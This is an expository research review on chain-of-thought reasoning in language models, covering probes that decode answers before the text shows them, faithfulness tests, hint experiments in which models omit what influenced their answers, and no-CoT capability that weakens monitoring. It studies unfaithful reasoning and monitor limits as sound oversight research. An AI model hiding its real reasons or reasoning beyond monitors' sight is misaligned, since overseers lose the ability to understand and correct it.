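Ni and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B in its thinking mode, which is closer to the reasoning models in the rest of this literature. Using ReProbe to choose among ten attempts raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 60.6%. The best reward model reached 63.0%, and a simple score based on Qwen's token probabilities matched ReProbe's 60.6% without any training.

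## When the answer can be decoded before the text reveals it

Most of the probes described so far predict whether an answer will be right. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which answer a model will give. On easy multiple-choice questions, the probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer before it had written any reasoning, while a second model that read only the text needed much more of the reasoning to do the same. The researchers call the reasoning written between these two points "performative". The experiments show that the answer was predictable early, but not that the later reasoning was unnecessary.

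The label for each attempt is the letter the model finally chose, so a perfect probe would output B whenever the model is about to answer B, even if B is wrong. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, checked this with a similar probe on Qwen3-8B. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time. High confidence from such a probe means that the model will probably stick with an answer, but that answer may be wrong.

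### Three ways to read a partial trace

Boppana and colleagues studied the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Both models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad test of academic knowledge, and from GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions usually take several steps of reasoning. The researchers then cut each chain of thought at many points and predicted the final answer from what came before the cut, using a probe, a forced answer and a text monitor.

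The probe is an attention probe, which reads the hidden states of all the tokens so far, instead of just one, and learns how much weight to give each. In a simple version from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), token i receives the weight

a(i) = exp(q·h(i)) / Σⱼ exp(q·h(j))

and, with four options, the score for option k is

score(k) = Σᵢ a(i) × (v(k)·h(i))

Training sets the vector q, which determines each token's weight, and a vector v(k) for each option. Suppose a trace has three tokens with weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, and their values for option B are −1, 4 and −1. The score for B is then 3.5. A linear probe on the last token would use only that token's value, −1.

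For R1 on MMLU-Redux, the best attention probe averaged 88.0% accuracy over all positions in the trace. The best linear probe reached 31.9%, little better than guessing. Boppana and colleagues explain that a single token at an arbitrary point in a long trace is unlikely to carry the final answer. Zhang and colleagues' linear probes had an easier task, because they read the hidden state just after the model had written an answer. Attention probes aren't always this much better. EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* compared them with simpler probes on a range of text classification tasks and found mixed results for versions with a single set of weights.

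Because the attention probe combines many tokens, it might work out some answers itself. To rule this out, the researchers trained another attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. But any classifier trained on random labels will score at chance on new questions, however powerful it is, so the result is little evidence against this possibility. A better argument is that the probe only takes a weighted average and compares it with four vectors, which is far too simple a computation to work out the answer to a history question.

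The researchers forced an answer by starting it for the model, so that the next token should be a letter. This needs no training, but it worked less well for smaller models.

The text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the question, the options and the reasoning so far, and had to infer which answer the model was heading for. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question itself and to treat discussion of an option as neutral. If the text showed no clear preference, the monitor was to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early.

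### How fast the text catches up

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were far ahead of the monitor at the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this with a performativity rate:

rate = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

To calculate the rate, they fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, subtract the probe's slope from the monitor's at every 5% of the trace, and average the differences. If the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over the trace while the monitor's rises from 10% to 95%, the average slopes are 0.15 and 0.85, and the rate is 0.70. A rate near zero means that, on average, additional text improves both methods' accuracy by about the same amount.

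| Model and benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate measures how quickly a gap closes, so it can be zero even when a large gap remains. If the probe rises from 45% to 75% and the monitor from 15% to 45%, the probe stays 30 points ahead and the rate is zero. R1's rate of 0.012 therefore doesn't mean that its text reveals everything the probe can decode. The probe was still ahead on GPQA-Diamond, by a smaller margin.

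The contrast between the benchmarks is also much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on the harder questions is about half its rate on the easier ones. The probes may distort this comparison, because the researchers trained them on MMLU-Redux and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where average accuracy was 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. A probe that transfers badly would make the answer look less decodable than it is. But forced answers, which don't depend on a trained probe, show the same pattern.

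### Larger models, earlier answers

Smaller models rely more on their reasoning to answer the same questions, so if a question's difficulty for a model affects how early its answer can be decoded, smaller models' answers should be harder to decode early. Boppana and colleagues tested this prediction on models distilled from R1.

| Model | Best probe's accuracy on MMLU-Redux, averaged over the trace |
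|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 88.0% |

The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller for the smaller models, particularly in the first half of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suggest that large models have memorised more of the answers. That is plausible, but the full R1 was also trained differently from its distilled versions, and most of the probes for the 14B and 32B models failed to find the answer, possibly because the probes' training was unstable.

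Han and colleagues did not reproduce early decoding with the 7B distilled model. A quarter of the way through its reasoning, their probe was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. However, the probe could read only the latest 64 tokens, so it would have missed an answer encoded in the question or in the first few sentences.

### A history question and a Python question

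Two of R1's answers illustrate the difference between performative and genuine reasoning. In one, the question asked for a historical term. The probe assigned a probability above 90% to option B, R1's eventual answer, as soon as R1 had read the question. R1 then wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times, while that probability hardly changed.

The other question gives a tuple (a fixed list) whose first item is "abcd" and asks what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3. In Python 2 this prints abcd, but in Python 3 it causes an error because the parentheses are missing. The probe at first predicted B, the Python 2 answer, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 considered the options. At step 38, R1 began to consider the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to C, the correct answer.

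Before step 38, the probe's output did not distinguish these two kinds of trace. In both, its confidence in one option was about 90% while R1 was still writing about the others. Boppana and colleagues call the history trace performative because nothing changed afterwards, which they could know only once the trace was complete. Stopping R1 when the probe reached 90% would have produced the wrong answer to the Python question.

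### Does backtracking reflect uncertainty?

If a model were only acting out its deliberation, it might write "wait" or "let me reconsider" just as often when its answer was settled as when it wasn't. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label each step in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They counted a trace as high-confidence if the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never dropped below that, which was true of 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces.

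R1 made 2.0 of these turns per 100 steps in the high-confidence traces and 4.5 in the others. GPT-OSS made more in both groups, at 5.3 and 9.6. The abstract's claim that such turns occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a lot is too strong, because in traces where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, R1 still made them at nearly half the rate it did in the others. Hard questions could cause both low confidence and more reconsidering, so the difference doesn't show that one leads to the other within a trace.

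The evidence on timing is mixed. Boppana and colleagues measured how often models reconsidered within ten steps of a shift of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's top probability. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as in stretches without one, while GPT-OSS reconsidered 59% of the time after a shift and 35% of the time without one. On GPQA-Diamond, the link disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. The results also changed considerably with the length of the window and the size of the shift, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent local relationship between shifts and reconsideration.

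### A predictable answer may be provisional

Researchers in this field have used "performative" in more than one sense. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used it in *Performative Thinking?*, a study of reasoning length. They trained transformers on records of maze searches and found that output length matched maze difficulty mainly when the maze resembled the training examples. Boppana and colleagues use the term for a gap between what a probe can predict and what a monitor can read, though some of that gap comes from how they set up the monitor.

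At the start of a trace, the monitor has no reasoning to read, and it is told not to use its own knowledge of the subject. That knowledge would help, because R1 is usually right on easy questions, so anyone who can answer one can predict R1's choice fairly well. The probe can draw on R1's knowledge, since it reads the hidden states of the question too. It was also trained on examples labelled with R1's final answers, whereas the monitor had only a prompt that encouraged it to abstain. A fairer comparison would train a text model on the same labels and let it use the question. On Kirin's puzzles, a trained text classifier did about as well as the probe, though they were predicting success rather than a particular answer.

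Even if the gap is genuine, the early prediction may represent either a settled answer or a first guess that the model will later check, as in the Python question.

A probe that seems to decode the answer early may only be detecting the option that the model is about to mention. Han and colleagues found this in Qwen3.5-4B on logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate named and another to predict the final answer, and applied both just before the model first named a wrong candidate. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, while the second was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

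The result was the opposite for Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. Han and colleagues used an attention probe over the whole trace, as Boppana and colleagues did, and could decode the final answer much more accurately than the next option the text would mention. Even before the text had referred to any option by letter, accuracy on the final answer was 40 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common letter. The reason for the reversal is unknown because the two experiments used different models, tasks and probes. But the MMLU result makes it unlikely that Boppana and colleagues' probes were only decoding the next few words.

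Decoding information from hidden states also doesn't show that the model uses it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes that could read the carried digits in addition problems from the hidden states of Olmo-3-7B. Dalton then replaced the hidden states just before a digit with those from a problem with the opposite carry. In 64 pairs of problems, this never produced the complete answer that the new carry implied. The intervention may have missed the right place, so the result doesn't prove that the model ignores the information.

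### Telling a guess from a settled answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where a model's tentative answer becomes final. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and recorded its confidence in that answer. The largest rise in confidence marks what they call the commitment boundary. In 3,119 traces by GPT-OSS-20B, this rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to emerge abruptly.

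The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the benchmark. Unlike Boppana and colleagues, Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty. But they excluded every question that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. Boppana and colleagues would expect the most performative text on those questions, so excluding them could hide much of the effect of difficulty.

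After the boundary, the models often rechecked their answers, but this had little effect on the outcome. Checking can still be useful. When a check catches a mistake, confidence may rise most at the correction, which would put that check before the boundary and leave only the checks that found nothing after it.

A system that acts during the reasoning has to recognise when an answer is final without seeing the text that follows. Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to sort each sentence into one of three stages: no confident answer yet, a temporary guess, or the final answer. On a 500-problem version of MATH, the probes labelled an answer final too early in 2% of traces for Qwen3-14B, 6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 16% for Gemma. On other benchmarks the rate was as high as 21%. Temporary and final answers therefore seem to differ in the hidden states, at least for some models. A "final"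 label from such a probe comes closer to showing that the answer is settled than a confident prediction of the answer letter does, because the probe's training data included guesses that the model later abandoned.

### What early exit saves

Boppana and colleagues also used their probes for early exit, returning the probe's top option as the answer instead of having the model write one. Goodfire, a company that researches model internals, summarized the study in *Reasoning Theater*, which gives the results for a confidence threshold of 95%.

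| Model and benchmark | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. The 30% roughly matches the table. With a lower threshold of 80%, R1 saved 40% on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of its accuracy. The 80% saving on MMLU is harder to reconcile. The paper's main text reports it for R1 at the 95% threshold with 97% of accuracy kept, but Goodfire lists a saving of 67.7% for the same threshold and accuracy. Neither source explains the difference. The lower figure seems safer to use, since it comes from a table where results for both models and both benchmarks are reported in the same way.

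The accuracy figures are relative to the model's normal accuracy. If a model normally answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, keeping 96.7% of its accuracy means answering about 87 correctly. So on MMLU-Redux, the reasoning R1 would have written after the probe reached 95% may have added about three correct answers in every hundred. Some of the loss could instead come from the probe misreading an answer R1 had already settled on. On GPQA-Diamond, the apparent gain of 0.8% is about one question and could easily be chance.

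There is also no comparison with giving every question the same number of tokens, the baseline that did best in Dong and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Pro. That baseline would be hard to beat here, because forced answers on MMLU-Redux were already accurate at the start of the reasoning.

### What training rewards

Boppana and colleagues attribute the gap to how developers train reasoning models. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as a cooperative activity in which speakers try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say neither too much nor too little. Training mainly rewards correct final answers, so it encourages relevant, well-supported reasoning, which usually helps the model reach them. The model gets no extra reward for being brief or for stating its likely answer early.

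This account doesn't require the model to be hiding anything. Goodfire says that "performative" isn't meant to imply deception, and that continuing despite high confidence may be rational if only accuracy matters. The account fits the results well, but Boppana and colleagues did not test it by changing the reward.

*Drop the Act* (2026) describes a training method that uses a fixed probe to identify steps written after the model could already give the correct answer, and discourages the model from writing them. In one grade-school mathematics problem, a model with ordinary training writes six more steps after that point, while the model trained with the probe stops there and gives the same answer. By shortening the text, such training would narrow the gap between when the probe detects that the model can answer and when the text gives the answer. It wouldn't necessarily make the model state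 a tentative answer sooner, and it could discourage useful checks if the probe misclassified a guess as a final answer.

### When text monitors match probes

For oversight, why a model chose an answer matters more than which answer it chose. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares how well text monitors and probes detect whether a model relied on a hint. The hint was a sentence added to the question, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and it always gave the correct answer. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitors saw only the version with the hint, so they could not establish reliance just by noticing that the answer matched it.

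A probe on the hidden states of the answer was the most consistent detector across tasks. In mathematics, monitors that read the chain of thought could match the probe, because a model that copied the hint often wrote steps that didn't lead to its answer. The chain of thought helped less on common-sense questions, where many different explanations can support the same answer, so a copied answer need not contradict the reasoning before it.

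The models had only about a billion parameters, wrote very short reasoning, and were given extra training to make them use the hints, so the findings may not carry over to R1 or GPT-OSS. The results do suggest why a text monitor may succeed on one task and fail on another. If only certain steps can lead to the correct answer, a reader can spot an answer that came from somewhere else. Multiple-choice questions that mainly test recall constrain the steps very little, and Boppana and colleagues found the widest gap between the hidden states and the text on such questions.

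## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Even when a probe decodes an answer early, the model may still need to write the remaining text to reach that answer or keep it. Researchers have to intervene to find out. They can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or add something to the prompt that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Papers describe both as tests of faithfulness, but the first measures whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, while the second measures whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

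### Cutting and corrupting the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several tests that alter a model's written reasoning. The researchers used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, on which its reasoning averaged four sentences. In one test, they cut the reasoning off at the end of each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA's algebra problems.

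Another test inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owned at least four. When the 24% was changed to 20% in the reasoning, the model computed 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The mistakes, like the cuts, changed answers most on AQuA and a set of logic questions. On the logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so the written steps can determine an answer without making it more likely to be correct.

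Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots was no better than answering immediately, so the extra tokens alone did not help this model. The model relied less on its reasoning when the task was easy for it. On seven of the eight datasets, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's.

### Counting how often a model mentions a hint

For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or fake metadata that contained an answer. When a model used the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought said so. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left it out were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omission.

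Anthropic then trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its reasoning and therefore to report its real reasons more often. The reporting rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one benchmark and 20% on another. The researchers point out that their questions did not require a chain of thought, and that it might be harder for a model to leave out its real reasons on tasks that do.

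Newer models mention hints more often, at least in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. It used six types of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer after a hint in the text in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

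These percentages depend heavily on the test. Young reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Anthropic found 39%. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. When Young replaced the language model that judged the reasoning with keyword rules and a panel of three other judges, R1's rate became 94.8%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59% for R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The ranking of reasoning models above ordinary ones is more informative than any single figure.

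When the model switched to the hinted option without mentioning the hint, the hint may not always have caused the switch. Young counts a hint as influential whenever the model's answer moves to the hinted option, which can also happen by chance. The weakest hint only reordered the options, and the model switched in 186 of 5,976 runs. If that is roughly the rate of chance switches, they would also account for about 186 of the 650 switches after another hint, which claimed that the model had given the answer before. Excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate for that hint from the reported 35.5% to about 50%. The correction hardly matters for the stronger hints because they changed thousands of answers.

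A hint can also influence the answer through written steps that never mention it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion swayed a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint, gave the same model the opening sentences of that chain, and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual.

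Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall. The word "wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. But they chose chains that ended in the hinted answer, and any such chain would tend to push a reader towards that answer. Chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful comparison.

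### Changing one step and letting the model continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran the inserted-mistake test on a much larger scale. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B-IT, an ordinary 9-billion-parameter chat model, on GSM8K, MMLU's exam questions and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They kept 7,691 correct solutions with at least three steps. In each, they changed a step about 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there.

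In one example, the original step is "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The altered step has her buying 7, for a total of 12. Jia and Mu sort what follows into three classes:

- Silent bypass: the model continues as if the step were correct and concludes that she has 8 apples.
- Self-correction: the model points out that the problem says 3, not 7, and arrives at 8.
- Error propagation: the model accepts the altered step and answers 12.

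On GSM8K, the researchers changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On the other two benchmarks, they used five kinds of false statement, such as confident assertions of a wrong answer, claims that ruled out the correct option, and negated facts. This produced 21,238 labelled continuations.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with unaltered reasoning | Error propagation | Self-correction | Silent bypass |
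|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% |

The split between bypass and self-correction is unreliable. Among continuations that recovered the right answer, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions given to the labelling model. Whether the error propagated is a more reliable distinction, since two human annotators who independently labelled 500 continuations agreed on it every time. However, the propagation rate for BBH is probably too high, because the automatic scoring misread some correct answers. In a small random sample, the annotators found error propagation in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. Their rate for BBH was still higher than for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (zero).

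### Easy and hard tasks

Error propagation rises as accuracy falls, which fits the contrast between easy and hard benchmarks in the decoding studies. But GSM8K differed from the other benchmarks in both difficulty and the kind of change, with altered numbers instead of false statements. Jia and Mu therefore tested false statements on GSM8K, which propagated only 6.5% of the time. They also tested altered numbers on BBH's multistep arithmetic, which propagated 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. Adding one to a number had about the same effect as doubling it.

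They attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of change. This overstates the role of difficulty, because the model measures difficulty only by which group of tasks a question came from, so it counts every other difference between the groups as difficulty too. Within multistep arithmetic, the kind of change mattered a great deal, as altered numbers propagated 64.5% of the time and false statements 18.6%.

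MMLU gives a cleaner comparison because all its subjects have the same format and received the same kinds of change. Error propagation was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. Lucky guesses may explain part of this difference. If Gemma either knows an answer or picks one of four options at random, an accuracy of 36% means that it knows about 15% of the answers and guesses another 21% correctly. More than half of its correct answers would then be guesses, which almost any change to the steps could alter. Rewording a step without making it false would show how many answers change even when no error is introduced.

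Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, with error propagation of 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had much lower rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu suggest that the distilled model learned to check its work through reasoning training. However, they altered the numbered solution that this model writes after its chain of thought. If the original chain of thought was still in the context, the model could have taken the right answer from there, so the result is weak evidence about whether it needed that reasoning.

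### Recovering from a bad step does not make the steps idle

Llama 3.1 8B's low accuracy on GSM8K without a chain of thought is hard to reconcile with Jia and Mu's description of the chain of thought on easy tasks as decorative. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas found that the model solved only 8.7% of GSM8K problems when told to give just the answer. In Jia and Mu's experiment, the same model recovered from an altered step in 87.5% of continuations. Jia and Mu tested only the 55.3% of problems that the model had solved with reasoning, but even if that group included every problem it could solve directly, those problems would make up less than a sixth of the group.

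The model probably corrects the altered step in the text it writes next, since it still has the question in its context and has room to redo the sum. The alteration then has no effect on the answer, even if the model could not have answered without writing steps. Jia and Mu's accuracy figures all come from runs with written reasoning, so they don't show how many questions Gemma could have answered without it.

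Inserted text may also have less influence than text the model would have written itself. Macar and colleagues compared the two in fictional scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage these actions changed the decision very little. Sentences with the intended meaning that were selected from many continuations sampled from the model had a much larger effect. Tests that insert unnatural mistakes could therefore underestimate how much a model depends on its own reasoning.

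Jia and Mu claim only to measure how much the text constrains the answer. A chain of thought that the model bypasses could still accurately describe the model's internal computation.

### What the probes predict

Jia and Mu also trained probes on Gemma's hidden states around the altered step to predict which class the continuation would fall into. The best probe for bypass was 79.4% accurate (AUROC 0.85), compared with about 67% for always guessing the more common outcome. For error propagation, a small neural network had the best accuracy, 86.2%, and the best linear probe had an AUROC of 0.78.

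Much of the probe's success at predicting bypass could come from recognising the benchmark. Bypass occurred in 94.5% of GSM8K cases, about 40% of cases from the other benchmarks, and 67% of the probe's sample, which implies that about half the sample came from GSM8K. A rule that predicted bypass for every GSM8K problem and no bypass for the rest would then be about 76% accurate, with an AUROC of about 0.80. There is some sign that the probe detects more than the benchmark. On a small set of human labels, it beat a rule that always predicted bypass by 21 percentage points on MMLU, but it only tied with that rule on GSM8K and did 6 points worse on BBH.

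Label errors had an even larger effect. A probe for all three classes was 99.9% accurate with the researchers' first, keyword-based labels, because it had learned to recognise the kind of change they had made. Its accuracy was 75.0% with corrected labels.

The probe directions were of little use for control, as in most of the steering experiments on correctness. Adding or subtracting a single direction had no measurable effect. Combining eight directions at the strongest setting changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases of error propagation.

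### Copying the last stated answer

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) demonstrates another weakness of corruption tests. Solutions to benchmark problems usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". A model that reads a completed solution before answering can copy the answer from that line. If a researcher corrupts the end of the solution, that line becomes wrong and accuracy falls, whether or not the model was using the reasoning there.

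Garcia gave Qwen2.5-3B complete GSM8K solutions and corrupted a third of the steps at a time. Its accuracy was 97% with the intact solution, 98% with the first third corrupted, 97% with the middle third corrupted and 21% with the last third corrupted. Most of that drop depended on the line stating the answer. When Garcia removed that line and kept the rest, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points instead of 76, and corrupting the middle third lowered it slightly more.

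A further experiment combined correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B gave the right answer.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The answer line affects the model's answer far more than the reasoning does, although correct reasoning makes the model somewhat less likely to follow a wrong line. In a larger test with correct reasoning and a wrong last line, the 3B model gave that line's answer 63% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so every time. Larger models did so less often, with Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 at 30% and Qwen2.5-32B at 1%. Position also matters, since Qwen2.5-7B mostly ignored a wrong answer placed before the question.

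Garcia proposes three checks for any corruption test: measuring accuracy from the question alone, recording where the solution states its answer, and corrupting the beginning, middle and end separately. The question-only check comes first because a model that can answer without the solution will also answer correctly when the solution is corrupted. Qwen2.5-3B passes this check, with 6% accuracy from the question alone and 97% with the solution.

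The objection applies more to some of the earlier studies than to others. When Lanham and colleagues cut off the last sentence, they often removed the stated answer, so some answers may have changed only because it was missing. The objection applies less to their test with inserted mistakes, because the model rewrote everything after the mistake, including the answer line. Jia and Mu also had the model rewrite the ending, but some of their false statements named an answer.

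On MMLU, errors propagated 31.0% of the time after a confident wrong answer, but only 8.5% of the time after a negated fact. Copying could explain part of that gap, but it does not explain the effect of difficulty, since negated facts propagated 32.4% of the time on BBH. Copying is clearest in Llama. When Jia and Mu inserted a confident wrong answer into its GSM8K solutions, it wrote nothing further 97.7% of the time, apparently treating the inserted answer as final. They leave this result out of their main figures.

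A model that copies its answer from the last line may still have needed the earlier steps, because in normal use its own reasoning produces that line. Garcia let Qwen2.5-3B write its own solutions to 200 GSM8K problems and stopped it after each step to ask for the answer. The model was right 1.5% of the time before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the whole solution. It could give few of the correct answers before it had written most of the steps.

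### Three properties of a chain of thought

A chain of thought can be necessary for the answer, describe what caused the answer, and show how confident the model currently is. These properties are independent, and much of the disagreement about faithfulness comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

Truncating the reasoning tests whether the answer depends on it, while hint experiments test whether the reasoning mentions something that influenced the answer. An answer can depend on reasoning that leaves out such an influence, as when an unmentioned hint steers the reasoning towards a particular answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. It replaces chains of thought that fail the hint test with three dots and counts the original chains as faithful if the answer changes. A change would show that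 the answer depended on the text, but a reader of that text would still not learn about the hint.

Boppana and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1's text often disclosed its leaning late concerns confidence, and it leaves open whether R1 needed that text.

An invented example shows how a chain can be necessary without disclosing confidence. Suppose a model has to find the price of 14 boxes of 12 pens at $3 a pen, with a 10% discount. It writes:

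1. 14 × 12 = 168
2. 168 × 3 = 504
3. 504 × 0.9 = 453.60

Suppose a model calculates a price in three lines, and gives the wrong price if it is made to answer after the first. It needs the other two lines. A probe reading the hidden state after the first line might still put the chance of success at 0.95, because the model nearly always finishes such calculations correctly. A reader couldn't infer that number from the text, since the three lines would look the same if the probability were 0.60. A rule that stopped the model at 0.95 would make it answer with two multiplications still to do.

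## How much frontier models can do without writing it down

Most of the probe experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat them on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's latest Claude models, because neither company releases the weights. What the public knows about frontier models comes mainly from the developers and from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation that tests models before release. They have measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. A model that can solve a problem this way doesn't need its chain of thought for that problem, so a reader may learn little from whatever reasoning it does write.

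### Solving problems with no written working

OpenAI calls a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning "no-CoT capability" (CoT is short for chain of thought). Researchers test it by making the model answer immediately and checking which problems it still gets right. They often report the result as a time horizon, which is usually how long a skilled person would need for problems that the model solves half the time.

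AISI tested the models on mathematics problems. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the Chinese news outlet Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技), Astra solved, without written working, problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates, and AISI cautioned in OpenAI's system card for Astra, a safety report on the model, that its estimate might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems during training.

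Students spend much of those 40 minutes looking for an approach, and a model that recognises the type of problem can skip that search. So the figure doesn't mean Astra fits 40 minutes of human reasoning into its hidden states.

At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes of this ability. They found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base models have lower perplexity. A base model is a model that has learned to predict text but has not yet had further training, such as reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well it predicts:

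perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(i))

Here N is the number of tokens in a text and p(i) is the probability the model gave to token i before seeing it. If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

One plausible reason for the link is that people often write down a result without the working. Suppose the third token is the answer to a sum. A model that could do the sum within its layers would give that token a probability near 1, and the perplexity would fall to about 2. But most tokens require no calculation, and perplexity also falls when a model learns more facts or better grammar.

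In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity is strongly correlated with the ability to reason without writing it down, and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. The correlation doesn't prove that lower perplexity causes the ability, since developers tend to improve data, size and architecture together. The correlation is still worrying because pretraining directly aims to lower perplexity, so developers can't easily stop lowering it.

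Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without a chain of thought. Their other measure is how well a model can shape its own reasoning text. This ability was low in the models tested for OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but it can grow with reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Wang and colleagues describe both measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

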